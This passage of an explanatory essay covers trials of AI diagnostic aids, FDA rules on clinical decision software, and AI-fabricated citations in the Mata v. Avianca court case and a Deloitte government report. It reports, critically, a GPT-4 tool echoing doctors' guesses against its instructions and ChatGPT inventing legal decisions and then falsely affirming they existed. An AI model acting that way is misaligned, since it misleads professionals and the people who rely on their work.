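Even a modest proportion of shared mistakes removes much of the benefit. The planted errors probably made the traffic light look better than it would in ordinary use. The researchers had added the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes that it had not made and had no particular reason to repeat. In a clinic, it would be rating its own mistakes, and the other two models might well have learned the same misconceptions from similar medical text. Researchers could measure the difference by repeating the trial with errors that ChatGPT had made on its own.

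Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. If two models are 100% confident and a third is 60% confident, the average is 87%. With a test accuracy of 85%, the light would be orange despite the third model's low confidence. A doctor might learn more from the reason for that low confidence, such as a laboratory result that doesn't fit the diagnosis, which the doctor could look up in the patient's record.

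A traffic-light signal that carries no information can do harm because it may guide people anyway, as a worthless certainty figure guided Warren and colleagues' participants. A hospital that wanted to use such a signal would need to count how often each colour accompanied a wrong recommendation among its own cases.

### Whether the doctor or the AI answers first

The doctor's own judgment can also serve as a second opinion, but only if the doctor forms it independently. A doctor who has already read the AI's diagnosis may find it hard to think of a different one. One obvious remedy is to have the doctor give a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

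*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared the two orders with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial with the same vignettes, had found no significant benefit from giving doctors ordinary GPT-4. The customised version was designed for collaboration, so it produced a comparison of its diagnoses and the doctor's, with criticism of each, and invited discussion.

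Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first and then consulted the AI scored 82%, up from 75% for their own initial answers. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. Answering first therefore did not improve doctors' results in this trial and may have worsened them.

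The AI's behaviour may be part of the reason. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI had instructions to disregard these answers in its own analysis, but it did not always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had answered first. An AI that repeats a doctor's guesses gives the doctor little new evidence, though the agreement may feel like confirmation. The software could avoid this by withholding the doctor's answer from the AI until both had answered. Everett and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

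After the doctors who answered first consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Nearly all of the falls were by one point out of four. More than 95% of doctors in each group said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses, so they could not have used that increase to identify the cases that got worse.

Medical students had the same difficulty. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 students rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy did not change, so they noticed its influence but could not tell whether it was good or bad.

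In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the scores of either group of doctors using it. In the earlier Lahore trial with a no-AI group, GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it. By these results, a doctor who always accepted the AI's diagnosis would often do as well as one who reviewed it carefully, or better. But averages hide the cases where the doctor's judgment is needed. LUMS, the Lahore university, reports that doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. Vignettes probably understate how common such cases are, because someone has already examined the patient and written down the relevant findings.

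### Results from working clinics

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a tool called AI Consult with real patients at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see most patients without a doctor, typed their notes as usual while GPT-4o read them in the background. The tool showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one. This resembles the workflow where the clinician answers first, except that the clinician doesn't have to ask for advice.

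NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which the tool helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until the tool displayed a yellow box with a message to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri could act on the message without trusting the AI's judgment because she could check the boy's heart herself.

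The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed results for 9,347 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. "Failure" included unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's.

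The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of the failure rate. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The result therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit or rare serious harms.

The tool did improve the written record. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 consultations and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. These ratings deserve some caution because the software let officers copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so a better written plan may not mean the patient received better treatment. The trial found no improvement in whether patients with fevers received the right antibiotics, or in the management of high blood pressure and child malnutrition, though some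 of those comparisons involved few patients.

Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested whether doctors were adopting AI assessments wholesale. An automatic classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors with AI assistance from those of doctors without it. The paper treats this as compelling evidence against direct adoption. The result suggests that doctors were not copying systematically on a large scale, but if they accepted a few wrong diagnoses from the AI, that would not make thousands of notes look different.

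Errors were much rarer in the Kenyan clinics than in the planted-error trials. Reviewers of 1,000 of the tool's red alerts rated 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had earlier found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of 1,469 records from 2024 (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). Neither figure is exactly the formula's *e*, since advice can be wrong without being unsafe. Still, both are far below 50%, and doctors who see errors only occasionally may check less carefully than volunteers who see one in half their cases.

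In these clinics, neglecting good advice appears to have been a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. The reviewers rated 92% of the red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% of them and ignored 23.2%. The reviewers considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers fully followed the AI in only 195 cases, so at least 521 of the unjustified responses involved advice they ignored or followed only in part.

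## The FDA test: whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation

American law gives great weight to whether clinicians are able to check AI advice, though some may check it carelessly or not at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exemption.

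To be exempt, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors and laboratory instruments. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a published treatment guideline. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Its developer must intend the professional to be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient. Software for diagnosis or treatment that fails any of these criteria remains a device.

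The FDA (2026) counts one blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. These rules on data don't prevent a drug-interaction checker like the pharmacist's from being exempt. The FDA's examples include software in which a professional enters several drug names and reads about known interactions. For that kind of tool, the exemption depends mainly on independent review.

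### The evidence each route demands

Developers can sell exempt software without first showing the FDA any evidence. Many low-risk devices also need no review before sale. Makers of most moderate-risk devices must show that their product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, while makers of the highest-risk devices need scientific evidence that the product itself is safe and effective. FDA clearance means that someone outside the company has examined the evidence, but it does not prove that a device improves patients' health, because claims of similarity often rest on technical testing without a clinical trial.

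On the exempt route, the clinician is supposed to do that examination. The FDA recommends that developers disclose the information below, but its guidance is not binding, and developers may enable review in other ways. The examples are invented and describe a tool that checks drug interactions.

| What the developer should disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and patients | For pharmacists dispensing to adults; not for emergencies |
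| Inputs, how to obtain them and the quality needed | Both drugs, their doses and a kidney test from the past month |
| Method | An LLM summarises drug labels and published studies |
| Data and validation results | Error rates on 1,000 settled questions, with a separate figure for kidney disease |
| Facts about this patient, including gaps | No recent kidney test in the record |

These disclosures give the pharmacist two kinds of support: validation results for judging how reliable the tool is, and details about the patient for checking this particular answer. The FDA also wants developers to describe their data well enough for clinicians to judge whether it represents their own patients, which is a practical response to the generality problem.

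Training on a large dataset does not make up for inadequate disclosure. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails the review criterion because the developer doesn't adequately disclose what information the software uses, how independent the validation data were or which variables led to the recommendation.

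Developers can also disclose too much, so the FDA advises them to put the most relevant information first. This is sensible given how easily a large volume of claims persuaded people in the political experiments. But the guidance sets no minimum accuracy for a product to qualify. National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) advises developers who want to stay outside device regulation to invest above all in labelling and a transparent interface. Developers therefore have a reason to show the basis of a recommendation, but less reason to pay for a trial.

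### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the change and a companion update on wearables allow more products onto the market without premarket review.

Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options, even when only one made clinical sense. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements in such cases ("enforcement discretion") if the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend one approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

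Two law firms describe this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says that software with a single recommendation can now count as exempt. Covington says that the FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute but chosen not to enforce it. The guidance supports Covington's reading, because software that issues a specific directive still fails the criterion on recommendations.

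Covington also points out that the FDA has not explained how developers should decide when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. In practice, the software may make that judgment for each patient. If it wrongly rules out the alternatives, the doctor has nothing to compare its recommendation with. Participants in Park and colleagues' study missed omissions like this more often than any other kind of error.

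The FDA still treats software for urgent decisions, such as sepsis alarms, as a device. It used to base this on the criterion about recommendations, but now relies mainly on the one about independent review, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke may qualify for enforcement discretion, but not if it predicts a heart attack or stroke within the next 24 hours. Covington notes that, beyond that example, the FDA has not said when a decision becomes time-critical.

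Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. Newer medical evidence supports the concern but suggests that urgency is only part of the problem. Doctors in the Lahore trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per written case, with no patient waiting, and planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

### Chatbots and tools for patients

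The guidance mentions AI techniques only in passing. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how generative AI products, such as chatbots for clinicians, could meet the criteria.

Software that advises patients or their carers cannot use the exemption, whatever sources it provides. This makes sense if the exemption depends on competent review, since few patients can assess a drug study. Under other policies, the FDA leaves some low-risk patient software alone, but Covington found that the guidance said nothing new about symptom checkers or health chatbots. Many patients ask general-purpose chatbots. The legal definition of a device depends on intended use, so a chatbot may fall outside these rules if its developer does not intend it for medical purposes.

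### One answer with studies and one without

Suppose a company sells two LLM products to pharmacies. A pharmacist asks both whether two drugs are safe together for a patient with failing kidneys, and both answer yes. The first product gives three well-written paragraphs and no sources. The second links to the full reports of two studies and explains how it chose them. It adds that one study included 40 patients with failing kidneys, and warns that this patient's record contains no recent kidney test.

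The first product fails the review criterion because the pharmacist can only reread its answer. The company would therefore need to meet the requirements for a device.

The FDA gives two examples of software that ranks treatments using a database of clinical studies. A tool for cancer drugs passes the test because it provides the full reports, explains how its developer selected the studies and identifies those that best match the patient. A tool for depression treatments fails because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best matches.

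To pass, the company would still have to design the product to supply such grounds routinely, because the FDA classifies software by its intended function. The linked studies must also be the real basis for the recommendation. If the LLM writes its answer first and then searches for studies that agree, it may leave out those that don't, and the pharmacist could read every linked page without noticing the omission.

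Describing the data is harder for the developer. A company can describe a database of clinical studies, but it could hardly show how well the vast amount of text used to train an LLM represents a pharmacy's patients. It could instead report how accurately the whole product answers questions about such patients, which would be more useful to the pharmacist. The FDA has not said whether such a report would be enough.

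### When a clinician can review but doesn't

The FDA's examples assume that clinicians have enough time and training to assess the studies. A pharmacist with a queue at the counter may have only two minutes to do this, and judging whether 40 patients are enough to detect an interaction takes some knowledge of statistics. The criterion concerns what the developer intends, so software could in principle meet it even if most users never opened a source.

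A defender of the rule can answer that it divides responsibility without guaranteeing good review. The developer supplies the grounds for a recommendation, and a trained, licensed clinician decides what to do with them and is accountable for mistakes. The FDA doesn't approve medical textbooks either, and a doctor who follows one without thinking cannot blame the agency.

This explains why Congress might want to keep the FDA out, but it doesn't justify the pharmacist's belief that the drugs are safe. If the pharmacist skips the studies, perhaps nobody outside the company has checked either the software or the answer. The comparison with textbooks is also weaker than it looks, because thousands of readers see the same page of a textbook and can report a mistake, whereas only one pharmacist may ever read an LLM's answer.

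Better testing could reduce this gap. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests to check whether their product meets the review criterion. In a demanding test, developers would plant errors that the linked studies contradict, then count how many pharmacists catch them in the time they normally have. This would show whether the product enables review in practice.

### When review makes decisions worse

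If the software is more accurate than the clinician, even diligent review could do harm. The physician Robert Wachter published a version of this argument by Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, who hold that keeping doctors in the loop will do more harm than good. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) agrees that doctors may sometimes get in the way when an AI system has a well-prepared set of facts. But he thinks the pair give too little weight to what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments.

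Recent results partly support the argument. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of doctors working through a case. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

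All of these cases were simulations. In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system under test starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to an answer. A second model answers from the patient's record and makes up a realistic result if the record doesn't have one. A third model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

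KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the doctors in Microsoft's simulated test could use textbooks and the internet. But they were not specialists working together, as they might be on a baffling case in a hospital, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a separate study in which an OpenAI model was correct or nearly correct in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for doctors. Because the doctors in Microsoft's test did not work together, the emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary practice, though the size of the AI's advantage may depend on the test.

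A simulated record also gives more reliable answers than many patients do. Wachter cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when laypeople described the case than when it received a written clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that these laypeople were relaying somebody else's symptoms, so "the worst headache of their life" could become just a bad one. They cite a study in which expert doctors favourably rated 97% of a Google system's attempts to elicit patient actors' complaints, compared with 50% for human doctors. But actors are easier to interview than frightened or confused patients, so neither study establishes how well Microsoft's system would question people in a clinic.

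Microsoft's figures compare AI with doctors working without it, so they do not show what happens when doctors review its diagnoses. To work that out, let *q* be the share of cases the AI gets right by itself, *h* the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones, and *f* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. Review improves accuracy when the corrections outnumber the new mistakes:

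(1 − *q*) × *f* > *q* × *h*

This becomes harder as the AI gets more accurate. The table shows what share of the AI's errors a reviewer must correct to break even.

| AI's accuracy alone | If the reviewer spoils 5% of right answers | If the reviewer spoils 10% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% |
| 83% | 24% | 49% |
| 95% | 95% | Impossible |

In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated consultations in Spain, doctors who could see the AI's suggestion answered wrongly in 18% of the cases where it was right and correctly in 12% of the cases where it was wrong. They were right 56% of the time overall, but would have been right 64% of the time if they had always accepted the suggestion. They had no reference works, so they lacked the means of review that the FDA's test is meant to ensure.

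Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite Zeltzer's study of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned patients in a structured online chat and recommended treatments, and doctors then saw the patients and made their own recommendations. The doctors' recommendations were worse, although they had access to the AI's. But the doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations, so the study is stronger evidence about the AI's quality than about the effects of review. The study also compared recommendations, and differences in their quality may not match differences in how patients fared.

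### Evidence for deferring to a system

A reliabilist would accept deferring to a system whose basis can't be reviewed if the system were reliable enough. A hospital would need evidence that it performs well on patients like its own, and a simulation is only a start. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's test did not establish patient outcomes. The company's researchers plan to test the system next at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where they will measure how well it sorts emergency patients by urgency.

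A hospital could first have a system record a recommendation for each patient without showing it to staff, so that researchers could compare the recommendations with later test results. If the system did well, a randomised trial could compare doctors who review its recommendations with a procedure that follows them automatically, except where the system gives none. Researchers would need to measure deaths, complications and missed diagnoses, because a system could diagnose more patients correctly and still make a few disastrous mistakes.

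Researchers need a large sample to show that dangerous errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a system makes fewer than one such error in 1,000 cases, they would need about 3,000 cases without one. They should report results separately for groups such as patients with failing kidneys, and the results would apply only to the version they tested.

A system can also be more accurate than a doctor but still not accurate enough to act on. If a risky operation calls for 95% confidence in the diagnosis, a system that is right 83% of the time doesn't provide it, even if unaided doctors do far worse. It may be best to order another test instead of relying on either the doctor's opinion or the system's output.

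In medicine, whether a tool needs a reviewable basis or demonstrated performance should therefore depend on whether review works. A pharmacist can often check an answer against a drug label in a minute and may easily spot an error. Clinicians don't have time to review the basis of a sepsis alarm carefully, so the alarm must be shown to work beforehand. The harder cases are tools whose basis clinicians could review but rarely do. Under the FDA's exemption, these tools face the fewest requirements before sale, although there is a strong case for testing their performance independently.

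European law is less likely to accept review as a substitute for such testing. It generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment, even if a doctor can inspect the software's reasons. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that need outside assessment, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since the doctors in the Lahore trial showed this bias despite their AI training.

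Article 14 does not yet bind makers of medical devices that use AI. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027 for these devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028.

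## Invented and unsupported citations in court filings and a government report

The FDA's review test relies on professionals being able to open and judge the sources behind a recommendation. Courts similarly rely on lawyers to meet their duty to check the decisions they cite. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a document citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up, which became the first widely publicised example of the problem.

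Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) recounts in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* that Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. He asked it to argue his side, then to "show me more cases", and it produced excerpts from six decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury after reading it for style, without looking at any of the decisions.

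Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. The court also searched for the decisions, then ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He filed more text from ChatGPT. One of these "decisions", *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a claim by a passenger who could not board an overbooked flight. The clerk of the court that had supposedly issued it confirmed that it was not authentic.

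Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, and said the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done when Avianca first questioned the cases.

### Asking the chatbot whether its cases are real

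Schwartz searched for *Varghese* and couldn't find it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that it was and that he could find it on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. It is unclear when he asked. He implied in his first account that the answer had misled him into trusting the cases, but in his second he said that he already suspected ChatGPT and that its answer confirmed his suspicion.

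The chatbot's answer was almost no evidence that the cases were real. Suppose a chatbot confirms 98% of the real decisions it cites and 90% of the invented ones. Its confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.09, which would raise a lawyer's confidence that a case was real from 80% to 81%. Now suppose that searching a full legal database finds 99% of real published decisions and an apparent match for 1% of invented ones. If the search finds nothing, the lawyer's confidence should fall from 80% to about 4%.

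Schwartz therefore had strong evidence that *Varghese* was fake without needing ChatGPT's opinion. He told the court he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get, but that explanation didn't fit the citation, which was to the Federal Reporter, a series of published decisions.

A model can recheck its claims more reliably when it has a document to reread, which ChatGPT did not have for *Varghese* because the decision did not exist. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems a set of research papers and examined 38 of the systems' claims that a paper closely matched a research question. When the systems rechecked those claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 right ones, so they were about four times as likely to keep a right claim as a wrong one.

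### How often it happens

*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-generated falsehoods in filings. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. According to the company Vaquill, the list had reached 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. NPR (2025) had reported 206 in July of the previous year.

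Charlotin sorts the errors into fabricated authorities, false quotations from real authorities, and misrepresentations of real authorities. His entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation, and seven misrepresented cases.

These figures count only detected cases, and nobody knows how many filings contain no false citation, so the figures can't be turned into a rate. A case was counted only if someone noticed the error, a judge wrote about it and Charlotin heard of it. He told NPR he suspected there were many more. The tenfold rise could come from wider use of AI, from opponents who have learned to check for false citations, or from both.

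Science has better figures because auditors have checked whole collections of papers. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found a fabricated reference in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and about one in 277 in early 2026. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes another audit, in which the company GPTZero examined all 4,841 papers accepted after peer review by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found fabricated citations in 53 of them (1.1%). Neither audit's rates apply to courts, where many filers have no lawyer and opponents have a strong motive to check.

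### Florida's certification rule

In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida amended the state's rule on signatures (*In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*). Since 15 June, anyone who signs a court filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers lawyers and people who represent themselves. A judge who finds a breach can reprimand the signer, strike the document, dismiss the case or order payment of the other side's costs, among other sanctions.

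Florida's rule applies whether or not the signer used AI. Several of the state's local courts had required filers to disclose their use of AI, but the Florida Supreme Court barred such requirements in favour of one statewide rule. Disclosure might have helped judges decide which filings to examine more closely, but a false citation does the same damage whatever produced it. New York's rule is aimed at people who plan to use AI. They must understand its limitations and make sure that their filings cite no fictitious authority, according to *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (Black, 2026).

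Another certification seems unlikely to change much. LoDuca had already sworn that his filing was true, and under Rule 11 of the federal rules, his signature also certified that he had made a reasonable inquiry into the law. LawNext (2026) notes that Florida's lawyers already certified that they accepted responsibility for what they signed. Someone who believes that ChatGPT is a search engine can sign any of these statements sincerely. Publicity has not stopped the problem either. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had expected the *Mata* story to "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, but now called that assumption naive.

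The part Florida added to its rule is stricter than the older part, which requires good grounds for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge". A signer who makes an honest mistake may still comply with the older part. The new part has no such qualification, so on its face a signer breaches it by citing a case that doesn't exist, even in good faith, although judges may still choose not to impose a sanction. In *Mata*, by contrast, Castel was acting on his own initiative and had to find bad faith before he could punish anyone. Stricter liability gives a busy lawyer more reason to look each case up. The rule also states exactly what to check, which may help people without legal training.

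The growth of Charlotin's list can't settle this argument, because certification could be preventing many false citations while wider use of AI produces even more. Researchers could instead draw random samples of Florida filings from before and after 15 June, look up every authority cited, and compare the change in the rate of false citations with the change in states whose rules stayed the same.

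### Three checks on a citation

A citation is good evidence only if the source exists, contains what the writer attributes to it, and supports the conclusion. Passing one of these checks is weak evidence that the citation will pass the next.

The fake *Varghese* opinion cited other decisions, some of which could not be found either. It cited *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital Corp.* at a volume and page of the Federal Reporter where a different case, *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, appears. A lawyer who checked only that there was a case at that location would have accepted the citation, so the check has to match the case name as well as the volume and page.

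*Varghese* also attributed statements to real decisions that don't contain them. It quoted the Supreme Court's decision in *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* on the purpose of the Montreal Convention, but the quoted words do not appear there. It cited *In re Rimstat* on how bankruptcy halts lawsuits, but that decision concerns penalties for misconduct by lawyers and doesn't discuss bankruptcy's effect on lawsuits. Finding such errors requires opening the decisions, though searching for quoted words takes only seconds.

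A real source can be quoted accurately and still not support the conclusion. For example, a study that found no interaction between two drugs in healthy volunteers does not show that they are safe together for a patient with failing kidneys. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured this failure by having models back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations and keeping only the quotations that matched the source. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judged whether the quotations supported the claims. By a strict standard, they supported 36% of GPT-4.1-mini's claims, 79% of GPT-5-mini's and 62% of GPT-5.4-mini's. By a lenient standard, the figures were between 87% and 99.8%. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to be partial support, where a quotation backs some of a claim and the model has added the rest.

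### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review an IT system that automates welfare penalties, such as pausing a person's payments. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found multiple errors in Deloitte's report within about a month of its publication in July 2025 (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*).

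An official had looked at the footnotes before then. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that, three days before the final report was due, the official sent Deloitte a list of broken links in 11 footnotes and some missing page numbers, described as "formatting issues". The official did not mention in the list that some of the cited works did not exist.

| What the July report cited | What was wrong | What Deloitte did |
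|---|---|---|
| A book by Lisa Burton Crawford on justice in the welfare state (six footnotes) | No such book | Substituted a chapter by Crawford and two others from a different book |
| An article by Carolyn Adams on lessons from social security | No such article | Substituted her article on the structure of an information regulator's office, and another by two different authors |
| An article by Terry Carney on automating compliance | Wrong title | Supplied the real title |
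| A quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order in *Amato v Commonwealth* | Neither the words nor the paragraphs exist | Deleted the quotation and revised its summary of the case |

On 22 August, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the report's substance. Five days later, a journalist asked about the *Amato* quotation, which was in the main text. *Amato* matters in Australian welfare law because it concerned "robodebt", an earlier scheme that used automation to claim debts from people on benefits. The report also misspelled the judge's name and gave the case the citation of an unrelated migration dispute.

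The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed that Deloitte could use AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte later told the finance department that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. In a September letter to Deloitte, which the employment department later released, senior official Tania Rishniw said that nobody had told her department this and asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back. CFO Dive confirmed that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value. Deloitte's chief executive apologised in October and accepted in a letter (Deloitte, 2025) that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

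### Whether the recommendations still stood

Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations were unaffected, and the department kept them. But Rudge told Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust the recommendations, because an AI had done the core analysis.

Rudge's argument goes too far. AI analysis of computer code can be right, and people can test it. The report also relied on interviews and department documents, and if these showed that the system had undetected defects, a missing law book would not change that. A Commonwealth Ombudsman report, which Tadros and Karp mention, also provided some outside support by finding that hundreds of welfare payment suspensions had been unlawful.

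But Deloitte's position conflates whether a recommendation is right, whether someone could support it, and whether the report did support it. According to the invented *Amato* quotation, officials must be satisfied on the evidence that a debt is owed. That may be sound law, and a lawyer might find a real judgment that supports it. But the July report gave readers no reason to believe a court had said it.

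The substituted references have the same weakness, because a work found after a claim was made may support the claim but cannot have been the reason for making it. If a consultant had taken a point from a source, Deloitte could have corrected the source's details. Instead, it replaced a work on social security with one on an information regulator.

Carney's article was real, but its relevance was disputed. Deloitte had cited it beside a recommendation for a strategy to govern the system's development, which included building the system from separate modules. The objection in the media enquiry was that Carney argues against excessive conditions on welfare payments. Deloitte replied that Carney opposes rigid, one-size-fits-all systems, and that a modular system would allow more individual treatment. Even if both claims are true, they show only that the article is compatible with the recommendation,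 not that it supports it. The case for modules would then depend on Deloitte's own reasoning, which a reader can assess without Carney's article.

The interview records are on file but not public, so readers have to trust that Deloitte reported them accurately. The false references give some reason to doubt that it did, because careless teams produce invented references more often than careful ones do. They would be a weaker reason if the mistakes came only from a separate formatting step at the end, as Deloitte's account suggests, but the firm's admission about its review processes makes that account harder to accept without evidence.

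After the errors were discovered, Deloitte's chief risk officer directed what the firm called an independent review. In its letter about the results, the firm listed corrected citations, a revised summary of *Amato* and clearer wording, and repeated that the findings stand. The department also checked each reference and recorded whether the work existed and whether its details were right. Neither the letter nor the department's record shows whether the remaining works supported the recommendations. An outsider could test that by removing the false references, listing what remains under each recommendation, and comparing a sample with the interview records and the code.

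Charlotin told AFP, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that lawyers sometimes win despite fake citations because they were right on the merits. A judge can look up the law and reach the correct result without help from the filing, but a government department usually pays for an expert review because it can't easily do the work itself.

### Audits of the sources AI systems supply

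Scandals reveal the worst errors, but they don't show how often ordinary answers lack support. Auditors measure this by opening each cited source and checking for claim-source support, meaning whether the source backs the statement it is attached to.

Wu and colleagues (2025) audited medical answers with an automated method called SourceCheckup. It generates medical questions, collects a model's answers and checks whether at least one source in an answer supports each statement, according to an earlier version of their paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024). SourceCheckup's judgments matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven LLMs were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, a 2024 system, about 30% of individual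 statements lacked support. The figures for whole responses are higher partly because a response fails if even one statement is unsupported.

Legal research tools search a database of real law before they answer, which should prevent most invented cases. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* lists the hallucination rates from those tests as 17% to 33%. These rates include wrong answers as well as citations that did not support the text, so they are not directly comparable with SourceCheckup's.

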